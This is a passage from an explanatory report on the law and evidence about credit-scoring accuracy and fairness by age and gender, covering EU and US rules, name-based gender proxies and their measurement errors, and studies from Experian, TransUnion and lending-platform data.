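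The change has been in force since July 21, 2026, but a court could still overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed with three other organizations, challenges the rule in a federal court in Washington. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, and written arguments are scheduled through January 12, 2027. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act permits disparate-impact claims. In 2015 it allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and bans discrimination by sex but not by age.

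### Rules in the European Union

EU Directive 2004/113 requires equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services, including financial services. It bans direct discrimination by sex. It also bans neutral criteria that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless they are appropriate and necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. An EU lender therefore cannot defend a model merely by showing that the model never received applicants' gender. The directive does not ban lenders from asking applicants for their gender.

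Statistical accuracy is not always a defense for using gender either. The directive originally allowed member states to let insurers charge women and men different premiums where data showed a difference in risk. The EU's Court of Justice struck down this exception in 2011, effective December 2012. Some lenders have nonetheless built credit scores from gender and other demographic data when they had no financial data about the applicant.

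Directive 2004/113 does not cover age. For credit, the main EU rule on age is in the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026. It bans discriminatory credit conditions on any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes age, but allows differences that objective criteria justify.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that develop and use credit models. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. At an online checkout, the high-risk rules could therefore cover the credit model but not the fraud check. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must also tell users, where appropriate,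 how the system performs for particular groups, but the act does not set a maximum accuracy gap.

Article 10 of the act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, avoid passing the data to others and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission matters mainly for attributes that EU data protection law treats as special categories, such as ethnicity, religion and health. Age and gender are not special categories, so a lender can test for gaps by age and gender under the ordinary rules if it has a lawful reason to hold the data.

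The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the reported start date is now December 2027.

### Estimating gender from first names

An auditor who lacks gender data can use a proxy, most often the applicant's first name. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* counted how often each first name belonged to women and men among about 600,000 Jobindex users who had stated their gender, then gave every other user the most common gender for their name. Users whose names were blank or not among those counted stayed unlabeled. If 70% of people called Robin are women, this method labels every Robin female and gets 30% of them wrong. Auditors of a fintech lender have also used first names to compare its predictions for women and men.

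The accuracy of such tools depends heavily on whose names they process. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared two name databases with three large language models. In a mostly Western sample of 300 political scientists, each of the five tools agreed with a human coder on at least 97% of the people both had classified. The researchers also tested 10,000 Chinese given names written in Latin letters, deliberately including many shared by women and men. Genderize.io, which uses name frequencies from many countries, labeled 79% of these names and picked the more common gender for 70% of those it labeled.

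Even with a perfect table of names, a tool that always chose the more common gender for a name would correctly classify only 80% of the people in this sample who had that name.

Error rates also differ by gender. Pipal and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 19,924 scholars reported their own identities. The tools misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men, and the best tool got the gender of 43% of Chinese women wrong. Every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents because none had a nonbinary category.

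Some tools look more accurate because they skip difficult names. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled only 8% of the Chinese names, and its labels matched the more common gender for 85% of those. But on the 735 names that Genderize.io also labeled, the two tools did equally well.

Leaving people unlabeled can also distort a comparison between groups. The researchers used the same model to classify North Carolina voters by race, which the voters had reported themselves. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average. The model's labels overstated this difference by 6.0 years, 4.4 of which arose because the model left some voters unlabeled, notably older Black voters. A credit audit would face the same problem if people without a gender label were more likely to be wrongly refused.

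### How a proxy's errors change a measured gap

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men would repay a loan, and a lender wrongly refuses 15% of the women and 5% of the men. The true gap is 10 percentage points. A tool that guesses gender from names mislabels 200 of the women as men and 100 of the men as women. If these mistakes are unrelated to who gets credit, the group labeled female contains 800 women, 120 of whom were refused, and 100 men, 5 of whom were refused. That group's wrong refusal rate is 125 out of 900, or 13.9%. The rate for the group labeled male is 75 out of 1,100, or 6.8%. The measured gap is only about 7 points because each group includes people who belong in the other.

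More generally, write *f* for the share of people labeled female who are women, and *h* for the share of people labeled male who are men. The rate among people labeled female is then a mixture of the women's rate, with weight *f*, and the men's rate, with weight 1 − *f*. The rate among people labeled male is a similar mixture. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (f + h - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

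In the example, *f* is 800/900 and *h* is 900/1,100, so the factor is 0.71. An auditor who knew the factor could divide the measured gap by it to get the true gap. To estimate the factor, the auditor needs a sample of applicants whose gender is known.

The correction fails if the tool's mistakes are related to the lender's decisions. For example, women whose names the tool misreads may be recent immigrants with little credit history. The table keeps the women's overall wrong refusal rate at 15% and changes only the rate among the 200 women whose names the tool misreads.

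| Wrong refusal rate of misread women | Rate among people labeled female | Rate among people labeled male | Measured gap (true gap: 10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, the same as other women | 13.9% | 6.8% | 7 points |
| 30% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 1 point |
| 5% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 11 points |

With a rate of 30%, the tool assigns the women who fare worst to the men's group, which almost eliminates the estimated gap. Dividing the estimate by 0.71 would raise it only to about 1.4 points.

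Measured gaps can be far too large for the same reason. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines how American auditors estimate race when lenders are not allowed to ask for it. It gives the example of two neighborhoods with 100 applicants each. Group A makes up 70 of the applicants in the richer neighborhood and 30 in the poorer one, and the rest are in group B. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighborhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who assigns each applicant to the neighborhood's majority group will find rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of 40.

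Chen and colleagues propose using probabilities instead of labels. Each applicant from the richer neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This method gives the correct gap of 40 points because applicants in the same neighborhood have the same chance of approval regardless of their group.

Using probabilities gives the wrong gap when the lender treats the two groups differently within a neighborhood. In a second example, the lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the richer neighborhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poorer one. The true overall gap is 10 points in favor of A, but majority labels give 46 points and probabilities give 18. If the lender instead favored A within each neighborhood, probabilities would understate the gap. Probabilities based on first names would likewise understate a gap against women if women called Robin were refused more often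 than men called Robin.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which the applicants' race was known. They estimated race from the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract. Labels overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while probabilities understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a label from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse.

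Labels can also understate differences between groups. In the North Carolina data, the labels from every tool understated the gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters by 36% to 65%, and probabilities understated it by more. Pipal and colleagues came much closer with BIRDiE, which estimates race and the outcome together. Using surnames and counties, it put the gap at 54.1 points, compared with a true gap of 52.9.

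BIRDiE assumes that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. The probability method instead assumes that race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same name in the same place. Either assumption could fail in lending, since first names also reflect age and national origin. Pipal and colleagues know of no validated method of this kind for gender.

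Both sets of tests concern race, and neither measures errors in credit decisions. An auditor can apply the same calculations to wrong refusals by including only people who would have repaid. But the probability that a person called Robin is a woman may differ between that group and the whole population, and the auditor would have to allow for any difference.

### Other ways to work with incomplete data

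*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for handling incomplete demographic data, including proxies. When some people's attributes are known, a developer can train a model to predict the rest and rely only on its more confident predictions. A developer can also ask only the people whose attributes would be most useful to learn.

When no one's age or gender is known, a developer can try to reduce errors using other recorded facts related to the missing attribute. Some methods instead train a model to do better for the people it currently serves worst, without knowing which demographic group they are in. The survey warns that these people may just be hard to classify. Helping them could make the model too sensitive to unusual cases without helping women or the young.

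A third idea is to require similar predictions for similar people, without using groups. The developer must then decide what makes two applicants similar. If similarity depends partly on the length of the credit file, for example, the rule allows a lender to treat most young applicants differently from most older ones.

With these methods, a lender can build a model without group data, but it still needs that data to check whether the gap has shrunk. Many of the methods in the survey were developed without complete attributes, but researchers tested them on datasets that contained the attributes so that they could compare error or approval rates between groups.

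### Choosing a remedy when labels are missing

An auditor may also have to recommend a way to reduce a gap. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested whether hiding people's race and sex changes that recommendation. The tests used data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, not from lenders, to predict income, employment, public health insurance coverage and whether someone had moved.

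Each simulated audit compared an ordinary model with four alternatives meant to reduce gaps, and used a fixed rule to recommend one. Tomar hid the labels of 20% to 100% of people at random. In other runs, the largest group by race and sex kept its labels at four times the rate of the other groups. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. But when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a new seed, the number that controls its random steps, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons.

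A new seed also selected a different sample of people, while hiding labels left the sample unchanged, so the two figures are not fully comparable. They show only that hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than repeating the whole audit did. The recommendation changed in 20.1% of cases when 80% of labels were available and in 60.2% when none were. With no labels, however, some of the alternatives became identical to the ordinary model, and counting identical models as one reduced the 60.2% to 43.7%.

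Missing labels can still be a problem. Tomar hid them only from the methods that train and adjust the models, and used the complete labels to measure the gaps and choose among the methods. A lender that had never collected gender could not measure the gaps or choose a method this way.

One of the alternatives sets separate cutoffs for each group to achieve "equalized odds", which in credit would mean the same rates of wrong refusals and missed defaults for every group. Tomar found that in 94.2% of cases where these cutoffs narrowed a gap by race or sex by at least one percentage point, they also widened a gap between combined groups, such as Black women and White men, or lowered accuracy for the worst-served combined group. The same thing happened in 55.0% of comparisons between two runs of the ordinary model, so chance variation could account for much of the 94.2%.

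The equalized-odds cutoffs reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combined group. Part of that loss arose because these cutoffs were chosen to balance accuracy between people with and without the predicted outcome, while the other methods were designed for overall accuracy. On a measure that weights both kinds of people equally, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-served group. Tomar calls this "levelling down" because the method makes groups more equal by making predictions worse for everyone.

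This happens because new cutoffs cannot make a model's scores more informative. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, both error rates were higher for younger people. If younger people's scores don't allow more accurate decisions, a lender can equalize both rates across the age groups by making worse decisions about older people. It would refuse 144 reliable older applicants instead of 72 and accept 24 older defaulters instead of 20, and no younger applicant would benefit.

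A limit on lost accuracy would have excluded most of these results. Only 1.7% of the improvements from equalized-odds cutoffs came from models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary model's. Of those improvements, 61.7% harmed a combined group by Tomar's measure, but the sample was too small to distinguish this rate from the 55.0% seen between ordinary reruns.

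## Credit-file studies of young adults

American credit files contain a date of birth, so researchers can compare a credit score's accuracy across age groups without a proxy for age. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, used files from the credit bureau Experian and found that a widely used score ranks people under 30 less accurately than it ranks everyone else. Their own, much stronger model ranked both groups more accurately, but most of the gap remained.

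### A credit score against a stronger model

The Experian panel is a random, nationally representative sample of one million households. Each quarter's data include over 200 facts about debts, payments and applications for credit, but not gender. The results cover 26.2 million quarterly records from early 2006 to mid-2016, of which 5.7 million belong to people under 30.

Albanesi and Vamossy count people as defaulting if they are at least 90 days late on any debt within eight quarters, the same outcome commercial scores predict. The default rate was 23% for the younger group and 17% for the older one.

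Their model averages the predictions of a neural network and gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors in the earlier ones. It uses 79 facts from the credit file, such as balances, missed payments and the number of cards, and leaves out age, income and location. They trained the model on files from one quarter and tested it on files from two years later, for example training on the second quarter of 2006 and testing on the second quarter of 2008. A lender could have done the same in 2008, because by then it would have known which people in the 2006 files had defaulted.

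The credit score's AUC was 0.824 for people under 30 and 0.865 for everyone else. The new model reached 0.881 and 0.913, so the gap narrowed from 0.041 to 0.032.

In pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the score ranked the two in the wrong order 17.6% of the time among young people and 13.5% of the time among older people. With the model, these error rates fell to 11.9% and 8.7%. The drop was slightly larger for the young in percentage points, but their error rate went from 30% higher than older people's to 37% higher.

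The improvement may not be due entirely to the algorithm. The researchers retrained their model every quarter, while the commercial score may have relied on older data. Scoring companies also accept constraints that the researchers did not impose, such as requiring a score to move in only one direction as a given factor worsens.

### The role of thin files

Albanesi and Vamossy attribute the score's weaker performance for young people to what is in their credit files. In their data, 89% of people under 30 had thin files, compared with 39% of older people. The young were also less likely to have a mortgage (9% against 38%), which the researchers treat as a sign of varied borrowing. The two groups differed less in missed payments, with 20% of the young and 17% of older people behind on at least one account.

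Part of the first contrast comes from the definition of a thin file, which is one with less than ten years of credit history or fewer than three types of credit product. Someone who opened a first account at 18 will have a thin file until at least 28, however many cards and loans they have. The average age in the younger group was 24, so the few members with thick files were probably mostly 28 or 29.

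To estimate how much thin files matter, the researchers calculated what young people's AUC would be if they had the older group's mix of thin and thick files. The credit score's AUC rose by 0.040, enough to close almost the whole gap. The new model's AUC rose by only 0.014, less than half of its gap. The estimate is approximate because it averages the AUCs of people with thin and thick files and ignores how well a score ranks people with thin files against people with thick ones.

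The paper also breaks the AUC down by type of file, but the printed age and income columns appear to be swapped. The figures fit the overall AUCs and the calculation above only when the columns are swapped back. The corrected figures are as follows.

| AUC | Score, under 30 | Score, 30 and over | Model, under 30 | Model, 30 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.824 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.913 |
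| Thin files | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Thick files | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Up to date on all accounts | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Behind on at least one account | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The credit score ranks older people with thin files no more accurately than young people with thin files, which supports the view that the file matters more than age. The new model is much less sensitive to thin files. But among people who are up to date on all their accounts, the applicants a lender is most likely to consider, the new model is more accurate than the score and the age gap is 0.05 with both.

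The researchers also used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among a model's inputs, to measure how much each type of information contributed to their model's predictions. The shares were the same for both age groups: 49% for amounts owed, 34% for payment history, 8% for length of credit history, and 5% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. They conclude that a person's credit file relates to their risk of default in a similar way at all ages.

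This is weak evidence for that conclusion. The shares come from a single model used for everyone, and they combine dozens of facts into five categories. A fact could predict default well for older people and badly for younger ones without changing the averages much. Training a separate model for each age group would be a more direct test, but Albanesi and Vamossy did not report doing this.

The researchers also suspect that the credit score gives too much weight to facts that count against young people. FICO, which produces the best-known American score, says the length of a consumer's credit history accounts for 15% of the score and new credit for 10%, compared with 8% and 5% in the new model. The comparison is rough because FICO's percentages come from its consumer website and the researchers do not name the score they tested.

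### Changes in young borrowers' rank

A more accurate model can raise or lower a group's average ranking. Albanesi and Vamossy ranked everyone by percentile, with the lowest risk at the top. People under 30 had an average percentile of 38.7 under the credit score and 40.5 under the more accurate model. The gain of 1.8 percentiles corresponds to about 10 points on a score that runs from 300 to 850.

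Young people who went on to repay gained more. The paper's regression coefficients add up to a rise of 2.8 percentiles for this group and a fall of 1.8 for young people who defaulted. The paper reports a loss of 4.5 percentiles for young defaulters, but that is roughly the gap between the two groups' changes, not the change in the defaulters' own rank. In *Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle*, Albanesi (2025) puts the loss at 6 percentiles, which matches the coefficient for default alone.

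Young people with scores of 660 or less rose by 5.7 percentiles on average, while those with higher scores fell by 2.5. Part of this would happen with any second ranking, because people whom the first ranking placed too low by chance tend to move up. But low-scoring young people still rose 3 percentiles more than older people in the same score range.

Rank can greatly affect access to credit. After adjusting for age, place and time, the researchers found that 17% of recent credit card applicants with scores from 500 to 600 opened a card, compared with 34% of those with scores from 661 to 780. But they did not simulate lending decisions, so their results do not show how many young people would gain or lose a loan.

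### Minority and low-income mortgage applicants

Blattner and Nelson found similar gaps among mortgage applicants but were much less optimistic that better models would narrow them. They compared applicants by income and by race or ethnicity, not by age. Their data came from a TransUnion panel of 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017.

The researchers had to find out whether refused applicants would have repaid. More than 90% of all applicants had some other loan or card on file, so the researchers checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years. By this measure, the AUC of the commercial credit score VantageScore 3.0 was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

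The researchers then built their own models from up to 219 facts in the credit file, using a standard statistical method and machine learning. Training a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight, barely changed the gap, which suggests the models' design was not its main cause. The separate models also used similar facts in similar ways. This is stronger evidence than the SHAP comparison by age because each group had its own model.

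The contents of the files explained more of the accuracy gaps. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and about twice as many minority applicants as others had only one or two. To measure the combined effect of file thickness, past defaults and having a mortgage, Blattner and Nelson used these factors to sort applicants into nine categories. Differences in how the groups were spread over these categories accounted for 46% of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants.

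The rest of the gap arose mainly among people with no past default. Less stable incomes or unreported missed payments could explain this. To test the second explanation, the researchers added payday loan records, which ordinary credit files usually omit, but this did not reduce the gap.

In their model of the mortgage market, giving disadvantaged groups credit scores as precise as other applicants' would reduce the differences in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people it made economic sense to lend to.

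### Whether a better model can overcome poor data

Blattner and Nelson conclude that better prediction technology cannot fix the gap, because the files of disadvantaged groups contain less information. Albanesi and Vamossy reply that their model predicts well even from thin files and files with past defaults. Albanesi also argues in her 2025 comment that a sufficiently sophisticated model may not need more data.

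Blattner and Nelson's models performed about as well as the commercial score. Their results show that separate models and new weights do not help at that level of accuracy, but do not rule out that a much more accurate model could reduce the gap. Albanesi and Vamossy had such a model, and it reduced the AUC gap by 60% for people in the bottom fifth of incomes and by 53% for people in mostly Black or Hispanic ZIP codes, but by only 22% for people under 30. Their challenge to Blattner and Nelson is therefore stronger for the kinds of groups that Blattner and Nelson studied than for young people.

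The studies also looked at different people. The Experian results cover everyone with a credit file, including many who were already behind on their debts. In about 8% of the records, the person was at least 90 days late on a debt when the model made its prediction, and such people usually stayed in default the next quarter. The model improved most on the credit score among people who were already behind on a payment. Among young people, it raised the AUC by 0.20 for those who were behind and by 0.05 for those who were up to date. A test on mortgage applicants, few of whom are likely to be far behind on other debts, would probably show a smaller benefit.

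The two studies are compatible on this narrower point. The gap that Blattner and Nelson could not attribute to the type of file lay mainly among people with no past default, and the age gap in the Experian data persisted among people who were up to date on their payments. In both cases, it remains hard to predict who will get into trouble when the file shows no sign of it. A better model can extract more from the files, but there is no evidence yet that it can make up for the lack of warning signs among the young.

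British evidence also suggests that accuracy can improve without narrowing the gaps. Bono, Croxson and Giles (2021), in *Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring*, used the credit files of 800,000 UK borrowers to simulate a switch from a traditional scoring model to machine learning, which was more accurate overall. They compared accuracy and error rates by gender, race, health and deprivation, but not by age. They found some differences between groups with the traditional model, and machine learning neither worsened nor removed them. The switch therefore did no apparent harm by gender, but this does not show that scores are equally accurate for women and men.

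*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, linked the credit files of over 25 million people to census and tax records. It found that people with the same credit score differed in risk by race and parental income. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years, compared with 47% of White borrowers. These differences were largest among people in their twenties, perhaps because their files contain less information. Other ways of calculating the score gave similar results, so the cause probably lies more in the files than in the formula.

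The same study illustrates the conflict between calibration and error rates. The score understated Black borrowers' risk relative to White borrowers', but among people who did not fall behind in the following four years, Black borrowers' scores were 71 points lower on average. Bakker and colleagues compared racial and income groups, so their results do not show whether scores overstate or understate the risk of young people as a whole.

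Some young adults have poor credit files because of missed payments as well as short histories. By age 25, 60% of people from the poorest fifth of families had a payment at least 90 days late on their record, compared with 15% of those from the richest fifth. Bakker and colleagues suggest that early missed payments can restrict later borrowing and so keep files thin. If so, some people's files would not improve with time alone.

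### Scores that rise with age and evidence on older borrowers

American credit scores rise by more than 40 points between the ages of 26 and 41, according to estimates that Albanesi cites. Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues explain this pattern in *Credit Scores and Inequality across the Life Cycle* (2025) with an economic model in which lenders gradually learn about borrowers' hidden characteristics. Albanesi objects that the model treats scores as unbiased, and argues that part of the rise reflects inaccurate scoring.

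Her data suggest that this part is modest. On average, people under 30 ranked 14.5 percentiles below older people with the credit score and 12.2 below with the stronger model, so better prediction removed only about a sixth of the difference. The rest is broadly consistent with young people's higher default rate, though neither figure shows whether their predicted risks are too high or too low.

Credit scores can vary with age even though age is not used to calculate them. The Federal Reserve's 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring found that many items in credit files, especially those about length of credit history, are closely correlated with age. It found no similarly close correlation with race.

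That correlation does not necessarily hurt the young. Avery, Brevoort and Canner, who studied American credit records for the Federal Reserve, tested whether some facts in those records influenced scores because they stood in for race, gender or age. They found no such effect for race or gender, but a limited one for age, which raised younger people's scores and lowered older people's. When they re-estimated their model to remove this effect, young people's scores fell. They traced the change to the average age of the accounts on file.

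This result does not necessarily contradict the suspicion that scores give too much weight to a long credit history, because the two tests measured different things. Avery and colleagues removed the influence of age from their own model, while Albanesi and Vamossy compared a commercial score with a more accurate ranking. A score could favor the young by the first test and still rank many reliable young borrowers too low.

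There is little direct evidence on how accurate credit scores are for older people. The Experian comparison groups everyone aged 30 to 84 together, so the average could hide a problem affecting people in their seventies. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Will Dobbie and others that found bias against older people in British lending, but bias in lending decisions does not show that credit scores rank older borrowers badly.

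### People without scores and smaller public datasets

Studies of credit scores leave out people who have none. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) estimate that 2.7% of American adults had no credit record in 2020 and that another 9.8% had a record but no score. They also lower the CFPB's widely cited estimate of adults without a record in 2010 from 11.0% to 5.8%. The original estimate had missed some files, including those containing only deferred student loans, which many young adults are likely to have. The corrected estimates have no breakdown by age.

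Recent computer science papers often study age with public datasets instead of credit-bureau panels. *findr* (2026) tests credit models on eight such datasets, comparing applicants aged 25 or under with older ones. Some of the younger groups are very small. Only 190 of the 1,000 applicants in the South German Credit dataset are young, and the researchers set aside 20% of the data for testing, so the test set has about 38 young applicants. If they defaulted at the overall rate of 30%, about 27 of them repaid, and one more wrong refusal would raise the group's wrong refusal rate by almost 4 percentage points.

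A large dataset can also contain few young adults. Give Me Some Credit covers 150,000 people, but only 2% are 25 or under. A 20% test sample would include about 600 people in that age group, perhaps 40 of whom defaulted.

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) reports a large gap on the same dataset for a model that does not receive age when making predictions. It uses the equal opportunity criterion, which compares how often a model correctly identifies people with the positive outcome in each group. The rates for two age groups differed by 12.7 percentage points. If default is the positive outcome, this is a gap in missed defaults, and wrong refusals could follow a different pattern. The figure is an absolute value, so it does not show which age group the model served worse.

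## Loan-record studies of women and men

American credit files do not record gender, so researchers who compare women and men usually need a lender's own records. These show what the lender knew about each borrower, what it charged and whether the borrower repaid. In studies from the United States, Lithuania and another EU country, women defaulted less often than men whose records indicated the same risk. Findings are less consistent on whether models also rank women by risk less accurately than men.

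### Profits on American personal loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* audits a large online lending platform in the United States, using 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 that averaged about $9,400. The platform used only software to approve and price loans. It gave the researchers all the data its risk model used, along with each borrower's monthly repayments. The platform had no record of gender, so the probability that each borrower was a woman was estimated from first names. This was not possible for 17% of borrowers.

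The researchers compared the profits on women's and men's loans, a test that the economist Gary Becker first proposed. If a lender judges risk correctly and prices each loan accordingly, loans to women and men should earn similar returns. If women's loans earn more, the lender has probably charged women too much for the risk they pose.

The measure of profit was the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which a loan's repayments, discounted to the day the loan was made, add up to the amount lent. Women's loans returned 9.1% a year and men's 8.3%.

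Comparing default rates would have been simpler but could have been misleading. Women defaulted on 10.5% of their loans and men on 11.8%, but that gap alone doesn't show that the platform held women to a stricter standard. Suppose a lender estimates every risk correctly and accepts everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most women who apply have a risk of about 3% and most men about 8%, the men it accepts will default more often, even though the same limit applies to everyone. Economists call this problem inframarginality, because the average depends on many borrowers whose risk is well below the limit.

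Prices can solve the problem. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and recovers nothing from people who default. It can earn 8% on both groups by charging 12.5% to borrowers with a 4% risk of default and 20% to borrowers with a 10% risk. But if a model that ignores gender assigns a 10% risk to women whose true risk is 8% and to men whose true risk is 12%, everyone pays 20%, and the lender earns 10.4% on the women's loans and 5.6% on the men's.

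This reasoning assumes that the lender wants the same return from everyone, but the platform set higher target returns for riskier loans. The researchers ruled out the possibility that it earned more from women because it considered them riskier. The platform's average target return was higher for men, and men's loans lost a larger share of the money lent. Its pricing policy should therefore have made men's loans slightly more profitable than women's.

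Men might also have been better at shopping around. If they turned down expensive offers more often than women did, the men who stayed with the platform would have been those with good deals. In a separate set of applications from 2021 to 2023, men accepted 13.8% of the platform's offers and women 15.4%. To test this explanation, the researchers predicted what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. Men's loans were still predicted to earn less than women's. The prediction came from a simple regression fitted to people who had accepted their loans, so it is only a rough guide for people who declined.

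A lender could also produce a profit gap on purpose, by charging more to customers who seem willing to pay more. The test measures only whether prices match risk, so it cannot distinguish this from an inaccurate risk model. To find out whether inaccurate predictions contributed, the researchers had to examine the predictions.

### The platform's risk estimates

The platform did not share its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same information, leaving out race and gender. The substitute's predictions matched men's default rates but slightly overstated women's. They also understated the risk of Black borrowers. When the researchers added estimated race and gender, the predictions became accurate for both women and men.

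The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks borrowers, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. By that measure alone, gender and race would seem not to matter.

Under the group-aware model, women's approval rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points and men's would fall by about 0.5. Men's average interest rate would rise by 0.3 points, while women's would stay about the same, perhaps because some of the newly approved women would pay high rates. Since the model received both race and gender, these changes are not due to gender alone.

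Because the substitute might not have the same errors as the platform's real model, the researchers also checked the result indirectly, using interest rates. The platform charged higher rates when its score indicated a higher risk, so borrowers with the same rate should have had roughly the same score. Among these borrowers, women defaulted slightly less often than men, which supports the result from the substitute model. An outside auditor could repeat the check without access to the score. The check works less well for a lender whose prices depend heavily on something other than risk.

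The researchers could not establish why the model overstated women's risk. They suggest that financial data may leave out help from family and friends, which can prevent a default when money is short. They consider the resulting price gap a possible case of disparate impact, the legal theory the CFPB has since removed from Regulation B. But American law forbids the correction they tested because it uses gender.

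A profit test cannot detect every kind of unfair treatment. If a lender turned away half its reliable female applicants at random but priced the remaining loans correctly, its returns on women and men would still be equal. The 9.1% and 8.3% figures are evidence about prices, and the substitute model and the interest-rate check are evidence about calibration, but none of them measures how often reliable applicants are refused.

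### Scores and prices that ignore gender

Credit scores may have a similar calibration error. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) describes a study by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang of the University of Illinois on subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records. Women's scores were 6 to 8 points lower than men's after adjustment for payment history, amounts owed and length of credit history. Yet women had equal or lower default rates than men with the same score. The scores also ranked men slightly more accurately than women for most types of loan.

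The 6-to-8-point difference is the weakest evidence of an error. American scores do not use gender, so a woman and a man with identical files get the same score. The difference must come from details in the files that the adjustment did not fully capture, and some of those details may be real signs of risk. The default rates are more informative because they show whether a given score means the same thing for women and men. Avery, Brevoort and Canner found that items in credit files did not act as stand-ins for gender, but a score can still mean different things for women and men because it leaves gender out.

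*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) examines default risk and interest rates on a Lithuanian peer-to-peer platform, where people borrow from individual investors instead of a bank. The researchers analyzed 9,707 consumer loans, 7.9% of which ended in default. Among borrowers with the same credit rating, age, loan amount and education, men's odds of default were 37% higher than women's. If a woman's risk were 6%, a man with the same recorded characteristics would have a risk of about 8%. But there was no statistically significant difference between the interest rates for women and men.

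Without these adjustments, men defaulted about 1.7 times as often as women. Some of that difference probably reflects age, since the men were 34.7 years old on average and the women 40.2. Income does not appear to explain the difference, because women defaulted less often in every salary bracket, even though their net salaries averaged €801 a month compared with €994 for men.

The adjusted result is evidence of miscalibration, because the same credit rating corresponded to different risks for women and men. It does not show whether the platform overstated women's risk, understated men's or did both. The researchers conclude that women were in effect subsidizing men, but they did not calculate the lenders' returns, so the size of any subsidy is unknown. They also had no data on borrowers' households and could not examine how the platform calculated its ratings.

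### What changes when a model includes gender

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, tested how including gender affects ranking and approval. They used 79,386 car loans that a major bank in an EU country made from 2003 to 2009. Women took out 27% of the loans. Only 1.3% of the women and 1.8% of the men defaulted, which the bank defined as missing two monthly payments in a row.

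The researchers built a standard scoring model from gender and 11 other facts about the borrower, the car and the loan. With the other facts held constant, men's odds of default were 58% higher than women's. But the AUC on loans held back for testing was 0.890 with or without gender in the model.

The choice of model still affected borrowers. The researchers looked at unmarried customers, because in many couples the man applies for both partners. They ranked these customers with each model and set a cutoff that refused 60% of them.

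| Share refused | Model without gender | Model with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried women | 54% | 45% |
| Unmarried men | 65% | 71% |

The two models had about the same AUC, but their approval rates for unmarried women differed by 9 percentage points. These rates do not show how many of the additional women approved by the model with the higher rate would have repaid.

The AUC hardly changed because other facts partly replaced gender, including whether the borrower worked in an occupation held mostly by women. In the model with gender, people in such occupations had 40% lower odds of default than people in mixed occupations. In the model without gender, their odds were 46% lower. Occupation now reflected part of the effect of being a woman, which helped men in those jobs but not women in other jobs. When the researchers also removed occupation, income and marital status, the three facts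 most directly linked to gender, the AUC fell to 0.881, so a lender that tried to remove every trace of gender would lose some accuracy.

The study is mainly about approval, but it also reports a large gap between men and women in how accurately the model ranked them by default risk. Without gender as an input, the model had an AUC of 0.914 for men and 0.794 for women. The test data included only 55 women who defaulted, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but there was also a gap of 0.06 in the larger sample used to build the model. Adding gender changed the level of women's scores much more than their order, and raised their AUC by only 0.002.

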